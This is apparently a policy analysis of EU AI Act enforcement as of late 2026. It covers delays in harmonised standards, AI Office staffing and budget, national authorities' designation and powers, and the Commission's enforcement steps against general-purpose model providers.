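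Drafting and assessment are much harder to follow. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and check drafts for problems early on. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that the committee finished the risk-management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. The enquiry draft is dated May 2026. A catalogue would have shown no movement during the five months in between, and an outsider could not have told whether the experts or the Commission were responsible. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed for more openness about this work.

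### Where the standards stood in late 2026

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. By 21 October 2026 the Official Journal had cited one standard and the rest were still in development, according to Marcelin (2026) in a briefing for the European Parliament's research service.

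The one cited standard covers only the duty under Article 17 to have a quality management system. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who implement the standard are presumed to comply with that article. They still have to show by other means that their training data are sound and that a human can oversee the system.

The number of requested areas covered by a cited standard, which was one out of ten in October, is a more useful indicator than the total number of published standards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, reports that JTC 21 had 18 published standards and 35 in development in July 2026. But the published ones include technical reports on environmental sustainability and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, and these give no presumption of compliance with the Act.

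CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026, created a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a text to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that they also stopped registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the enquiries for the requested standards were complete. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus. In late October nine areas were still not covered, and CEN and CENELEC looked unlikely to meet the target in full.

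The quality-management standard took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the Official Journal would cite the risk-management standard between mid-April and mid-May 2027, 201 to 231 days before the Annex III duties start, which would just satisfy the six-month yardstick. One precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, though, and the risk-management standard may prove more contentious because it addresses what makes a system safe.

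Missed deadlines for standards are limited evidence of weak enforcement. The average European standard takes six years to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, and the Commission wants to cut that to four. At the average pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2029. The first AI standard took about three years and five months, which is fast by comparison. The original deadline allowed less than two years, so much of the recorded delay comes from an unrealistic timetable.

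No standards are being developed for general-purpose models. Marcelin reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and that it presented the GPAI code of practice as a comparable tool. Signing or following the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that following a cited standard would. Without a request there is no due date, so neither measure captures the missing standards.

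### Punctual but vague or lenient

Neither measure assesses content. A guideline could come out a year early and still leave the difficult question open, or answer it so leniently that hardly any company has to change what it does.

The draft transparency guidelines exclude systems that cannot engage in an "exchange of information" with a person, but Mondaq points out that they do not define the phrase. A provider with a borderline system would learn little from receiving the text earlier.

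Leniency is harder to judge, because people disagree about which limits are sensible and which are loopholes. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the campaign group CDT, argued that the draft dealt too weakly with risks to fundamental rights such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Publishing that draft by the May deadline would have improved the on-time share without addressing this objection. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has a similar worry about the Act's filter that takes some systems in sensitive areas out of the high-risk category. FRA wants authorities to apply the filter narrowly so that it does not become a loophole.

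The draft classification guidelines are fairly strict. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), keeping a human involved does not take a system out of the high-risk category, and neither does splitting it into several smaller systems, because the Commission would assess them together.

These clauses suggest a way to check quality. An observer can list the passages in a draft that close a loophole, then mark each as kept, tightened, loosened or dropped in the final text. This still requires judgement, but the observer makes the list before lobbying over the final version ends, and people who disagree about how strict a guideline is overall can usually agree on whether a particular sentence was kept.

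### Warning signs

The simplest warning sign for standards is that the Official Journal has cited none twelve months before the Annex III duties start. The twelve-month mark was 2 December 2026, and the sign did not appear because the Journal had cited one standard seven weeks earlier. Passing this test is not reassuring, since one standard out of ten is enough to pass it.

A stricter test is due on 2 June 2027, six months before the duties start. The warning sign is that either fewer than five of the ten areas have a cited standard or risk management has none, and the Commission has not proposed common specifications for the gaps. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if standards are not ready. The Commission's inaction is part of the test because missing standards can be due to slow experts, whereas leaving this back-up unused would be the Commission's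 own choice. It would also strengthen the case for another postponement just as the window for a "stop the clock" proposal opens.

For guidelines, the main warning sign would be the lack of final high-risk classification guidelines by the same date. They would then be at least 485 days late, leaving companies under six months to find out whether the heaviest duties apply to them. A final version that drops the rule against splitting systems would also be a warning sign, even if it came sooner.

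If the guidelines on the intimate-imagery ban were published a few weeks after 24 February 2027, that would be an ordinary delay. It would be more serious if an authority declined to act on a complaint because the guidelines were not final, especially if the complaint concerned an app built to digitally undress people, since the meaning of "reasonable" safeguards is irrelevant in such a case.

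## AI Office staffing and budget

Guidelines and standards have little effect unless somebody checks whether companies follow them. The AI Office is responsible for doing this for the most capable models, and it needs staff to read each provider's risk documents, test the model and, if necessary, build a case that will stand up in court. The office employs about 145 people, but only half of them work in the two units that supervise companies, and about a quarter work in the unit for the most capable models.

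### Which headcount to track

| Date | Whole office | AI safety unit | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – | Press |
| May 2026 | More than 125 | – | Commission website |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 | Reply to a parliamentary question |
| 28 July 2026 | – | 36 | Press |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | Commission official |
| About 1 August 2026 | – | 37 | Press |

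The 2025 figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the May figure from the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, gave the June figures in a reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. For the summer, the figure of 36 comes from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The official's figures come from Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The figure of 37 comes from the Croatian news site tportal, which relays reporting by Politico.

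The office's totals are much larger than the safety unit's figures because four of its six units work on robotics, innovation policy, health and what the Commission calls "societal good". Even the safety unit's count includes support staff. For example, the European Commission (2025) advertised for an administrative agent there.

Another common figure is about 35. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish site Dagens PS, applies the number only to staff who supervise the most powerful models, which fits the 38 people the official counted in the safety unit. Touzet's wording leaves out roughly half of the relevant staff, because the official also counted 34 people in the regulation and compliance unit.

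The best single number to track is filled posts in the safety unit, known internally as A.3, because that unit supervises the models that could do the most harm. The compliance unit, A.2, should have its own column, since its lawyers investigate companies but also help write guidelines. The safety unit's share of staff is

*staff in the safety unit ÷ staff in the whole office*

The share is 25% (36 of 145) using the press figure and 26% using the official's figure. The two units together have 72 people, or 50%.

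Virkkunen's figures give a higher share, about 29%. If the safety unit had over 40 staff in June and 38 at the end of July, it lost at least three people just before its powers began. But the two counts may differ in whether they include trainees or seconded national experts, so an observer should ask for the definition before calling this a decline.

The AI Office's staff has grown more slowly than planned. According to Transformer, in autumn 2025 the office intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to at least 160. Seven months after that deadline, it had 145.

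### The 38 posts and the call for 40

Soares reported on 30 July 2026 that the Commission had proposed 38 new posts for the AI Office, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. AP reported the next day that the EU was expanding the office with 38 more people who would begin monitoring AI companies, which could easily be misread as meaning that they were about to start work. The proposed posts are also easy to confuse with the safety unit's existing staff, who happened to number 38.

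The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications by 8 September for about 40 contract jobs, mainly in the safety and compliance units. These are probably the same posts as the 38 in Soares's report, since both sets are for enforcing the Act, both depend on the 2027 budget and the numbers almost match. This is an inference, because neither source links the two sets. Adding them to get 78 would probably count the same jobs twice.

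By early December 2026 the Commission had probably filled none of the posts, because the call offers them "over the year 2027". Parliament gave its final approval to the 2027 budget, on which the posts depended, on 25 November, but this does not prove that the budget includes them. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* lists extra money for areas including research, transport and humanitarian aid, but does not mention the AI Office. The call also lets the Commission postpone or stop recruitment, and makes recruitment subject to the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034.

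Even if all 38 posts are filled, the office may gain less spare capacity than 38 extra people would otherwise provide, because the Commission justified the posts by the office's new enforcement tasks. The financial statement attached to the Omnibus proposal, in the version circulated by the Council of the EU, also ties the budget increase to new tasks. One of its two performance indicators is the number of AI systems that the office has to supervise. This measures workload, so it must be divided by staff to indicate capacity. With 38 more people, the two units would grow by 53%, from 72 to 110. If their workload grew by more than that, there would be more work per person than before.

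### Better measures than the total

| Measure | How to calculate it | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Filled posts in the safety unit | People in post on a fixed date | 38 (July 2026) |
| Technical share | Staff with technical backgrounds ÷ all staff in the unit | More than half (June 2026) |
| Time to hire | Days from the opening of a call to the recruit's first day | More than 280 for at least some recruits from the first calls |
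| Departure rate | Leavers in a year ÷ average staff in that year | Unknown; at least two leavers in 2025 |
| Senior vacancies | Months without a permanent post-holder | About 18 for the head of the safety unit, now filled |
| Models per supervisor | Systemic-risk models ÷ filled posts in the safety unit | 0.5 if there were 20 models (an invented number) |

The share of technical staff needs tracking in 2027. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The new call covers technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals but gives no number for each role, so the office could fill all 40 posts and gain few people able to test a model.

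Hiring has been slow from the start. The office's first calls, for technology specialists and administrative assistants, opened on 7 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). 280 days later, on 12 December, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described them as still "undergoing recruitment". At the same pace, recruits from the July 2026 call would start no earlier than April or May 2027. A European Commission vacancy notice for a legal officer (2026) sets a nine-month probation for contract staff at that level, so some would still be on probation when the Annex III duties begin on 2 December 2027.

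Pay is one reason. Transformer found that the office's job postings offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at top AI companies can earn seven figures. The 2026 jobs also start with a one-year contract, renewable up to a total of six years. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission must offer competitive salaries and secure contracts to attract people able to supervise the top AI companies.

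The office also recruits from a small pool because its staff must be EU citizens. Transformer reports that pressure to balance staff across the 27 EU nationalities has slowed hiring further, though the staffing consultant it quotes suspects this pressure reflects an unspoken political wish rather than a rule. The job notice for legal officers encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries but says selection is strictly on merit. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that the office had lost some good candidates who took other jobs while they waited.

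Departures are harder to observe, because the Commission does not name junior officials. An observer with two headcounts and the number of recruits can work them out:

*leavers = staff at the start + recruits − staff at the end*

If the safety unit began a year with 38 people, recruited 15 and ended with 45, then eight people left, but the headcount alone would show only a gain of seven. Transformer found on LinkedIn that at least two members of the office moved to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Politico, as relayed by tportal, reported that Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. He may be one of the two.

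Long vacancies in senior posts do more damage than the same number in junior posts. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole office, managed it in the meantime. The think tank Centre for Future Generations complained about the vacancy when the office was just over 100 days old. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to head the unit. He is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

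The post of lead scientific adviser took about as long to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, in August 2026. Both posts are now filled.

To calculate models per supervisor, an observer needs a count of systemic-risk models. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of them and keep it up to date. Companies often release several variants of one model, so counting model families measures supervisors' workload more accurately.

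### What the office spends on enforcement

The most quoted budget figure is €46.5 million, which Transformer attributes to the Centre for Future Generations. Transformer does not say which years the figure covers or whether it includes salaries, so it should not be used as the office's annual enforcement budget.

The EU's own budget documents are a better source, but they do not make the sum easy to find. Working Document II, one of the European Commission's *Working documents 2027* (2026), gives staff numbers for the Commission, including external staff. The Council of the EU's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) sets out the agreed amendments line by line. Its lines follow spending programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, whereas the AI Office is part of a Commission department. Its enforcement budget therefore has to be assembled from parts:

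*enforcement budget = pay of the safety and compliance units + outside evaluation contracts + computing and testing tools + a share of overheads*

Public figures allow a rough estimate of only the first part. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024), legal and policy officers earn about €4,100 to €8,600 a month. If all 72 people in the two units were in that range, their basic pay would total €3.5 million to €7.4 million a year. The 38 extra posts would add €1.9 million to €3.9 million. Allowances, pensions, office space and the higher pay of senior staff would raise these sums.

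These amounts are small in a 2027 budget with €199.7 billion in commitments, so authorised posts and suitable candidates are more likely to be scarce than money for salaries. Other departments also want these candidates. heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU* reports that the Commission's 2028–2034 budget proposal describes a shortage of experts in IT security and AI, after earlier staff cuts of 5%.

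The AI Office's spending on innovation should be counted separately from its spending on enforcement. The office supports GenAI4EU, which promotes generative AI in 14 industrial sectors, and a strategy to increase the use of AI among smaller firms. Funding for these programmes could double without paying for any model evaluations. Until separate accounts exist, the best available substitute is the division of staff, which suggests that about half of the office works on enforcement. This is probably an overestimate, because the compliance unit also writes guidance.

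### Capacity outside the office

The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, according to FCT's *Call experts for the European Commission's AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held its first meeting shortly before August 2026. The panel can alert the office to systemic risks, and the office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

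The scientific panel's 60 members are advisers, not staff, so it would be a mistake to add them to the AI Office's headcount. If each gave ten days a year (an invented figure), the panel would supply 600 working days, about as much as three full-time employees. The panel is useful more for its rare expertise, which the office could not hire at the salaries it pays.

For evaluation contracts, an observer can record the days of testing purchased, the kind of risk tested and the number of models covered. Contracts can expand capacity faster than recruitment, but AI Office staff still have to specify the tests and judge the results. Contracts also depend on the supply of outside evaluators, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports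 the Commission department that houses the AI Office.

### Comparison with two other teams

AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff, more than twice the EU safety unit's entire staff a year later. According to Transformer, AISI's starting budget was £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. AISI could pay above usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

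AISI studies models but does not enforce a law, so it doesn't need paralegals to manage case files or lawyers to defend fines in court. The AI Office needs both, as well as people who can test models, so with the same headcount it would have less technical capacity. AISI is still a useful benchmark for the staff a European government can recruit when it relaxes its rules on pay and nationality.

The Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act is a closer legal comparison for the AI Office. Christoph describes that team as larger than the AI Office's and experienced in competition cases, though he gives no number. The team opened its first formal proceedings within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms. It examines how platforms moderate content and manage risks, whereas the AI Office's safety unit has to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon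 or could escape human control. The two teams' work overlaps when a very large platform has AI built into it.

### How many people are enough?

| Who | Estimate | What it covers | Staff in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Demain | At least 160 by 2030 | Supervision of GPAI models | 38 in the safety unit |
| Axel Voss, member of the European Parliament | At least 200 | Safety and compliance units | 72 in the two units |

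On these figures, the office has 24% of the staff Pour Demain recommends and 36% of the staff Voss wants, but the percentages are not comparable because the estimates cover different work. The 24% is approximate because the compliance unit may do some of the model supervision included in Pour Demain's estimate. Dagens PS mentions a need for more than 150 people but gives no calculation.

*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have also asked for 160 by 2030. Their request endorses the same target rather than providing an independent estimate.

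Neither Christoph, who reports the Pour Demain figure, nor Transformer, which reports Voss's, explains how it was derived. A transparent estimate would start from the workload:

*staff for model reviews = models per year × people per review × months per review ÷ 12*

If the AI Office reviewed 20 models a year and each review took four people three months, it would need 20 full-time staff for reviews alone. If a thorough review took six months, it would need 40, and if the number of models then doubled, 80. These inputs are invented, but they show that staffing needs depend heavily on how thoroughly the office intends to examine each model. Investigations, incident reports and complaints would require more staff.

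Pour Demain's target would also require faster hiring than the office has yet shown. One unit would have to grow from 38 people in July 2026 to 160 by the end of 2030, a net gain of about 28 a year. The whole office gained fewer than 20 people between autumn 2025 and July 2026. The Commission has not adopted the target, so missing it would not show that enforcement is weakening.

### Warning signs

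The clearest warning would be a drop in the safety unit's staff. Press figures in summer 2026 ranged from 36 to 38, so a difference of one or two people means little. An official count below 36, made in the same way as the July one, would be a warning. So would a staff of 38 or fewer on 30 July 2027, unless most of the new recruits went to the compliance unit.

If the budget authorised about 40 posts, having fewer than 20 filled on 25 November 2027 would be a warning sign. That date is a year after Parliament approved the budget and a week before the Annex III duties start. Slow recruitment alone could explain a small shortfall, given how long the office's earlier hiring took. Cancelling the recruitment call would be a stronger sign because it would be deliberate, and an observer could count it without waiting until November.

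Six months without a permanent head of the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser is a warning sign. Another is an unexplained fall below half in the share of the unit's staff who are technical, even if total headcount rises.

Another indicator is how many of the first one-year contracts the Commission renews when they start to expire in 2028, under a new long-term budget. If it lets many lapse, it will lose supervisors soon after they have learned the job, just as the high-risk rules begin to create work for them.

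## National authorities: designation, powers and resources

National authorities, not the AI Office, oversee most AI systems used in hiring, credit and exams. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up these authorities, but 16 of the 27 had not finished by 9 November 2026, 464 days after the deadline.

### What each state had to do

Every EU member state had to appoint at least two authorities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that check some high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority polices systems already on the market, and one in each state also serves as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other governments. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) adds that states also had to lay down rules on penalties and fines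 by the deadline for appointing these authorities.

According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities should be able to monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documents and data sets, request corrections and impose penalties. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other evidence is not enough. They must accept complaints from any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach.

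Naming an authority doesn't give it all these powers. The AI Act binds companies directly, but national law still has to specify who can order an inspection, what procedure leads to a fine and which court hears the appeal. Without such rules, a company would have a good chance of getting a fine annulled. In a letter to governments before the deadline, the European Commission listed appointing authorities and, "where necessary", empowering them as separate tasks. Regulators of products such as lifts or medical devices already have inspection powers under product law, but they too need penalty rules for breaches of the AI Act.

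### A four-step readiness scale

A state's score is the highest step it has reached without skipping one.

| Step | Evidence to look for | States at or above this step, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority named | A government decision or an entry on the Commission's list | 21, including 10 with only a provisional decision |
| 2. National law in force | A law that makes the appointment final and sets penalties | At most 11 |
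| 3. Power to investigate and fine | A clause that gives the named authority these powers, and its start date | At least 1 (Italy), at most 11 |
| 4. Staff and budget allocated | Posts or a budget line specifically for the AI Act | No EU-wide count |

Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not taken the first step of naming an authority, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, which relays reporting by Politico. The Commission confirmed that another ten governments had made only provisional decisions that still needed formal approval. The remaining 11 could have passed the second step, but some of them may still lack penalty rules.

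The rule against skipping steps matters for countries like Spain, which has a specialised agency for supervising AI. In April 2026 the Commission still marked the agency's appointment as pending, so Spain scored one regardless of how many staff the agency had.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of member states with an authority range from eight to all 27. The European Parliamentary Research Service found eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. There were still eight in mid-April, or five without the three that awaited final adoption (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain).

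At the other extreme, the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* concluded that every state had complied. It counted every regulator of products or sectors in which AI might appear, including the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Many of these bodies will have some role under the Act, but a government can have them without having decided who will supervise AI hiring tools. CMS also counted 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, including 19 in Austria and 20 in Belgium, but neither country had named a market surveillance authority by November.

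Pending decisions cause much of the remaining disagreement. France planned to make its consumer and competition directorate, the DGCCRF, its contact point, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, but France's entry on the April list was blank, while Luxembourg's pending choice was included. The tracker run by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, avoids this problem by separating authorities that are officially designated, proposed but pending, and not identified. But its outline dates from January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute last updated its overview on 17 June, so neither tracker can be used to confirm the November figures.

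Three states were counted as having no regulator on 2 December, the figure used earlier to measure slippage, compared with six in November. Bulgaria, Hungary and Slovakia may have named authorities since the November count, or the two reports may have used different definitions. The difference shouldn't count as progress until their authorities appear on the Commission's list.

Final appointments rose from five in mid-April to 11 on 9 November. At that pace, the remaining 16 states would finish in May 2028, more than five months after the Annex III duties start. The true pace may be slower, because the April list may have left out appointments the Commission was still processing.

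### Ireland, Italy and Estonia

Ireland's enterprise minister issued regulations designating the country's authorities on 25 July 2025, eight days before the deadline, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*. By mid-September Ireland had about 15 authorities, and its government described the country as one of the few states fully ready to enforce the Act, Euronews (2025) reports. However, naming authorities is only the first step on the four-step scale.

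Ireland also planned a national AI office. Technology's Legal Edge's *Ready, set, regulate* (2025) lists its intended tasks: coordinating the other authorities, giving them access to technical experts, acting as the contact point, and promoting AI through a regulatory sandbox. The enterprise minister was still the contact on the Commission's list in April 2026, so the office had apparently not taken over that role. Once the office has staff, an observer should distinguish those who support enforcement from those who promote AI, as with the AI Office in Brussels.

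Italy took 380 days after naming its main market surveillance authority to complete that authority's powers. A law of 23 September 2025 gave the role to the national cybersecurity agency, 52 days after the EU deadline. A second implementing law, published in Italy's official journal on 8 October 2026, granted the remaining powers, according to Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026), a commentary by an Italian practitioner. This law lets the agency inspect companies without notice. The agency also enforces the EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services, so it already holds records on many of the companies it may inspect.

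Estonia has no entry on the April list. The Commission criticised it for the delay in the second half of 2026, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Justice minister Liisa Pakosta replied that the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term, after the election due in March 2027. Estonia is not among the six countries that had no authority in November, so it is probably one of the ten with a provisional decision.

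Pakosta partly blamed the EU for changing its AI legislation in the meantime. That reasonably excuses some of the delay, because the Omnibus moved the boundary between the AI Office and national authorities. But the Commission proposed the Omnibus 109 days after the deadline, and it never postponed the duty to appoint authorities. Pakosta would also prefer a single EU-level supervisor. That could save small countries money, but waiting for one leaves Estonia without effective supervision under the current law.

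### The first national actions

Reports from late November 2026 mention no national fine or corrective order under the Act. On 30 November, Legal 500 still expected Italy's first published decisions. At the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, governments compared their experience of market surveillance and the banned practices. Uuk's account of that meeting describes no specific case, and the Commission's page on national authorities lists none. These sources give limited coverage of the 27 countries and could easily miss a small order published only in Latvian or Portuguese.

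The absence of fines is weak evidence in any case. National authorities can so far enforce only the bans, the transparency duties and a few lesser rules, and many of them lack the powers to do even that. A fairer measure takes account of how long they have been able to act:

*national action rate = orders and fines ÷ days for which authorities have had full powers, added up over all states*

By 2 December, Italy had added at most 55 days to the denominator of the action rate. Estonia will add none until its authority has powers, so its lack of fines will not lower the rate before then. The readiness scale already records Estonia's delay.

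The numerator should also exclude enforcement against AI companies under other laws. Italy's competition authority, for example, is investigating an AI company over potentially unfair contract terms, including broad licences over users' content. That investigation would have been possible without the AI Act.

Complaints could become visible before fines do. The Commission launched an online complaint tool in August 2026, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and complainants can also go to a national authority. An observer should record how many complaints each authority has received and decided, and how long the decisions took. A rise in complaints may mean only that more people have heard of the tool.

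### The Commission's lever against late states

The Commission can take a government that misses a deadline to court through the infringement procedure. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and the government usually has two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission may send a reasoned opinion, which sets out the breach and a deadline for ending it. If the breach continues, the Commission can refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. When a state fails to notify laws that implement an EU directive, the Commission can ask for a fine in this first case. But the AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would normally have to win one case and then, if the state still didn't comply, bring a second to seek a fine. A government that expects this can delay for years with little penalty.

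The Commission acted much faster under the Digital Services Act. Member states had to designate a coordinator by 17 February 2024, and 67 days later the Commission sent letters of formal notice to six of them, Agence Europe reported. Lacourt (2024) notes in *European Commission sends letter of formal notice to six member states* that Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had not designated a coordinator, while Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Portugal had designated one but not given it the necessary powers. The Commission therefore treated designating a coordinator without those powers as a breach. Agence Europe reported that the Commission also sent letters to 18 states for failing to appoint a body under the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing.

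By 9 November 2026, almost seven times as much time had passed since the AI Act's deadline as had passed between the Digital Services Act's deadline and those six letters. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, was still asking the Commission to open formal proceedings, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. ERR News does not specify whether the criticism of Estonia came in a letter of formal notice, so it cannot be counted as one.

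The Commission still pursues infringement cases in general. In September 2026, it wrote to all 27 states about pollution rules and to 26 about gas and hydrogen markets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*. The AI Act is not among the laws in that report. The Commission may have held back on the AI Act because, until the summer, it needed the same governments' support for the Omnibus.

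Much earlier, soon after the deadline, 31 digital rights organisations called for action in a letter published by epicenter.works, writing that almost no state had met its obligations. According to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*, they thought the Commission's lack of response was making governments more hesitant. This is plausible, because a government has little reason to hurry when it sees 15 others face no consequences.

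The Commission's use of infringement cases can be tracked with two numbers, the share of late states with an open case and the days from the deadline to the first letter. The share was apparently 0 out of 16 in early November. The Commission announces many of its cases in packages, such as the one EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) covered on 19 November, and keeps a public register of infringement decisions (European Commission, 2026). Anyone updating the count should search the register, because press summaries cover only some of the cases in a package. The entry for each case should give the state, the date of every step and the alleged failure, so that cases about a missing authority can be distinguished from cases about missing powers.

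### How unequal capacity affects the whole EU

The Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, and to report on those resources to the Commission. Less evidence is publicly available. PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, as saying in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke". He added that countries already struggled to fund their data protection agencies and were losing AI experts to companies that paid far more.

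Data protection is a useful comparison, but weak authorities cause a different problem there. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base usually leads cross-border cases. An overstretched lead authority can delay a case that affects people in every member state.

Under the AI Act, an authority can act against a system sold in its own country even if the provider is based elsewhere. It then notifies the Commission and the other states. If one of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. If none does, the other states must restrict the system too, so each needs an authority able to do that.

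This arrangement makes breaches more likely to be detected in widely sold systems. If a tool is on sale in five countries and each authority has an independent 10% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one detects it is 41%. If three of the five countries have no working authority, the chance falls to 19%. For a tool sold only in one of those three, it is zero. Unequal capacity therefore matters most for local systems, such as software that one country's schools or welfare offices use in their own language.

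Designating an authority matters even more when the government itself may be breaking the rules. Biometric Update reports that Hungary introduced a law allowing facial recognition to monitor Pride events, a use that legal experts say the Act prohibits. In November 2026, Hungary had still not named an authority to supervise such uses.

Counting member states can exaggerate the gap in designation, because the six without an authority make up 22% of states but only about 10% of the EU's population. The best way to compare resources is by the number of full-time posts dedicated to the AI Act, both in total and per million inhabitants. The total matters because testing a complex system takes roughly the same expertise in Malta as in Germany. The number of authorities is a poor substitute, since 15 bodies that each add the Act to one employee's existing duties may have less capacity than one team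 of ten.

### Warning signs

It is a warning sign if a state was still below the third step on 2 August 2026, a year after the deadline, and faced no infringement case. On the November figures, at least 16 states and possibly as many as 26 were in this position, unless the register shows cases that the press missed. This is evidence of weak enforcement against national governments and, through them, against providers of AI systems. It has little bearing on how strictly the AI Office treats developers of general-purpose models.

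The number of late states was already known when this threshold was set, so a later test will be more informative. It would be a sign of weak enforcement if, on 2 June 2027, six months before the Annex III duties start, any state had neither named an authority nor received a reasoned opinion from the Commission. The Commission could still meet this test if it sent letters of formal notice by the end of January 2027, which would leave two months for replies and two more to prepare the opinions.

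For authorities with powers, the sign of weak enforcement is having no dedicated AI posts six months after those powers take effect. Italy's agency should be checked for this in spring 2027. It already has a large cybersecurity role and could assign AI inspections to existing staff without hiring anyone.

Tracking should also cover how cases end. If the Commission dropped a case against a state once the government had named an authority but given it no powers, it would be accepting less than it demanded under the Digital Services Act in 2024.

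## Information requests, model evaluations and formal proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (RFIs) 22 days after it gained the power to do so, and more than 30 companies received one. By 4 December 2026, the European Commission had confirmed no stronger action under the AI Act. Bloomberg reported that day that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January.

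### The enforcement ladder

The Commission has several powers over GPAI providers and exercises most of them through the AI Office. The table lists these powers roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Step | What triggers it | What the company must do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | The AI Office wants to discuss how a provider complies | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary | Usually nothing |
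| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The Scientific Panel suspects that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk or belongs in the systemic-risk class | Nothing yet | Nothing, unless the panel or the Commission announces it |
| RFI (Article 91) | The AI Office needs information to check compliance, or the panel justifies a need for it | Answer correctly and completely by the deadline | Whatever the Commission, the company or the press discloses |
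| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The company's answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model | As for RFIs |
| Formal proceedings (Article 101) | The Commission suspects conduct that it can fine | Nothing new at first | Probably an announcement, though the procedural rules require none |
| Required measures (Article 93) | The provider has to change something to comply, or an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | Carry out the measures, which can include withdrawing the model | At least the effects, if the model leaves the market |

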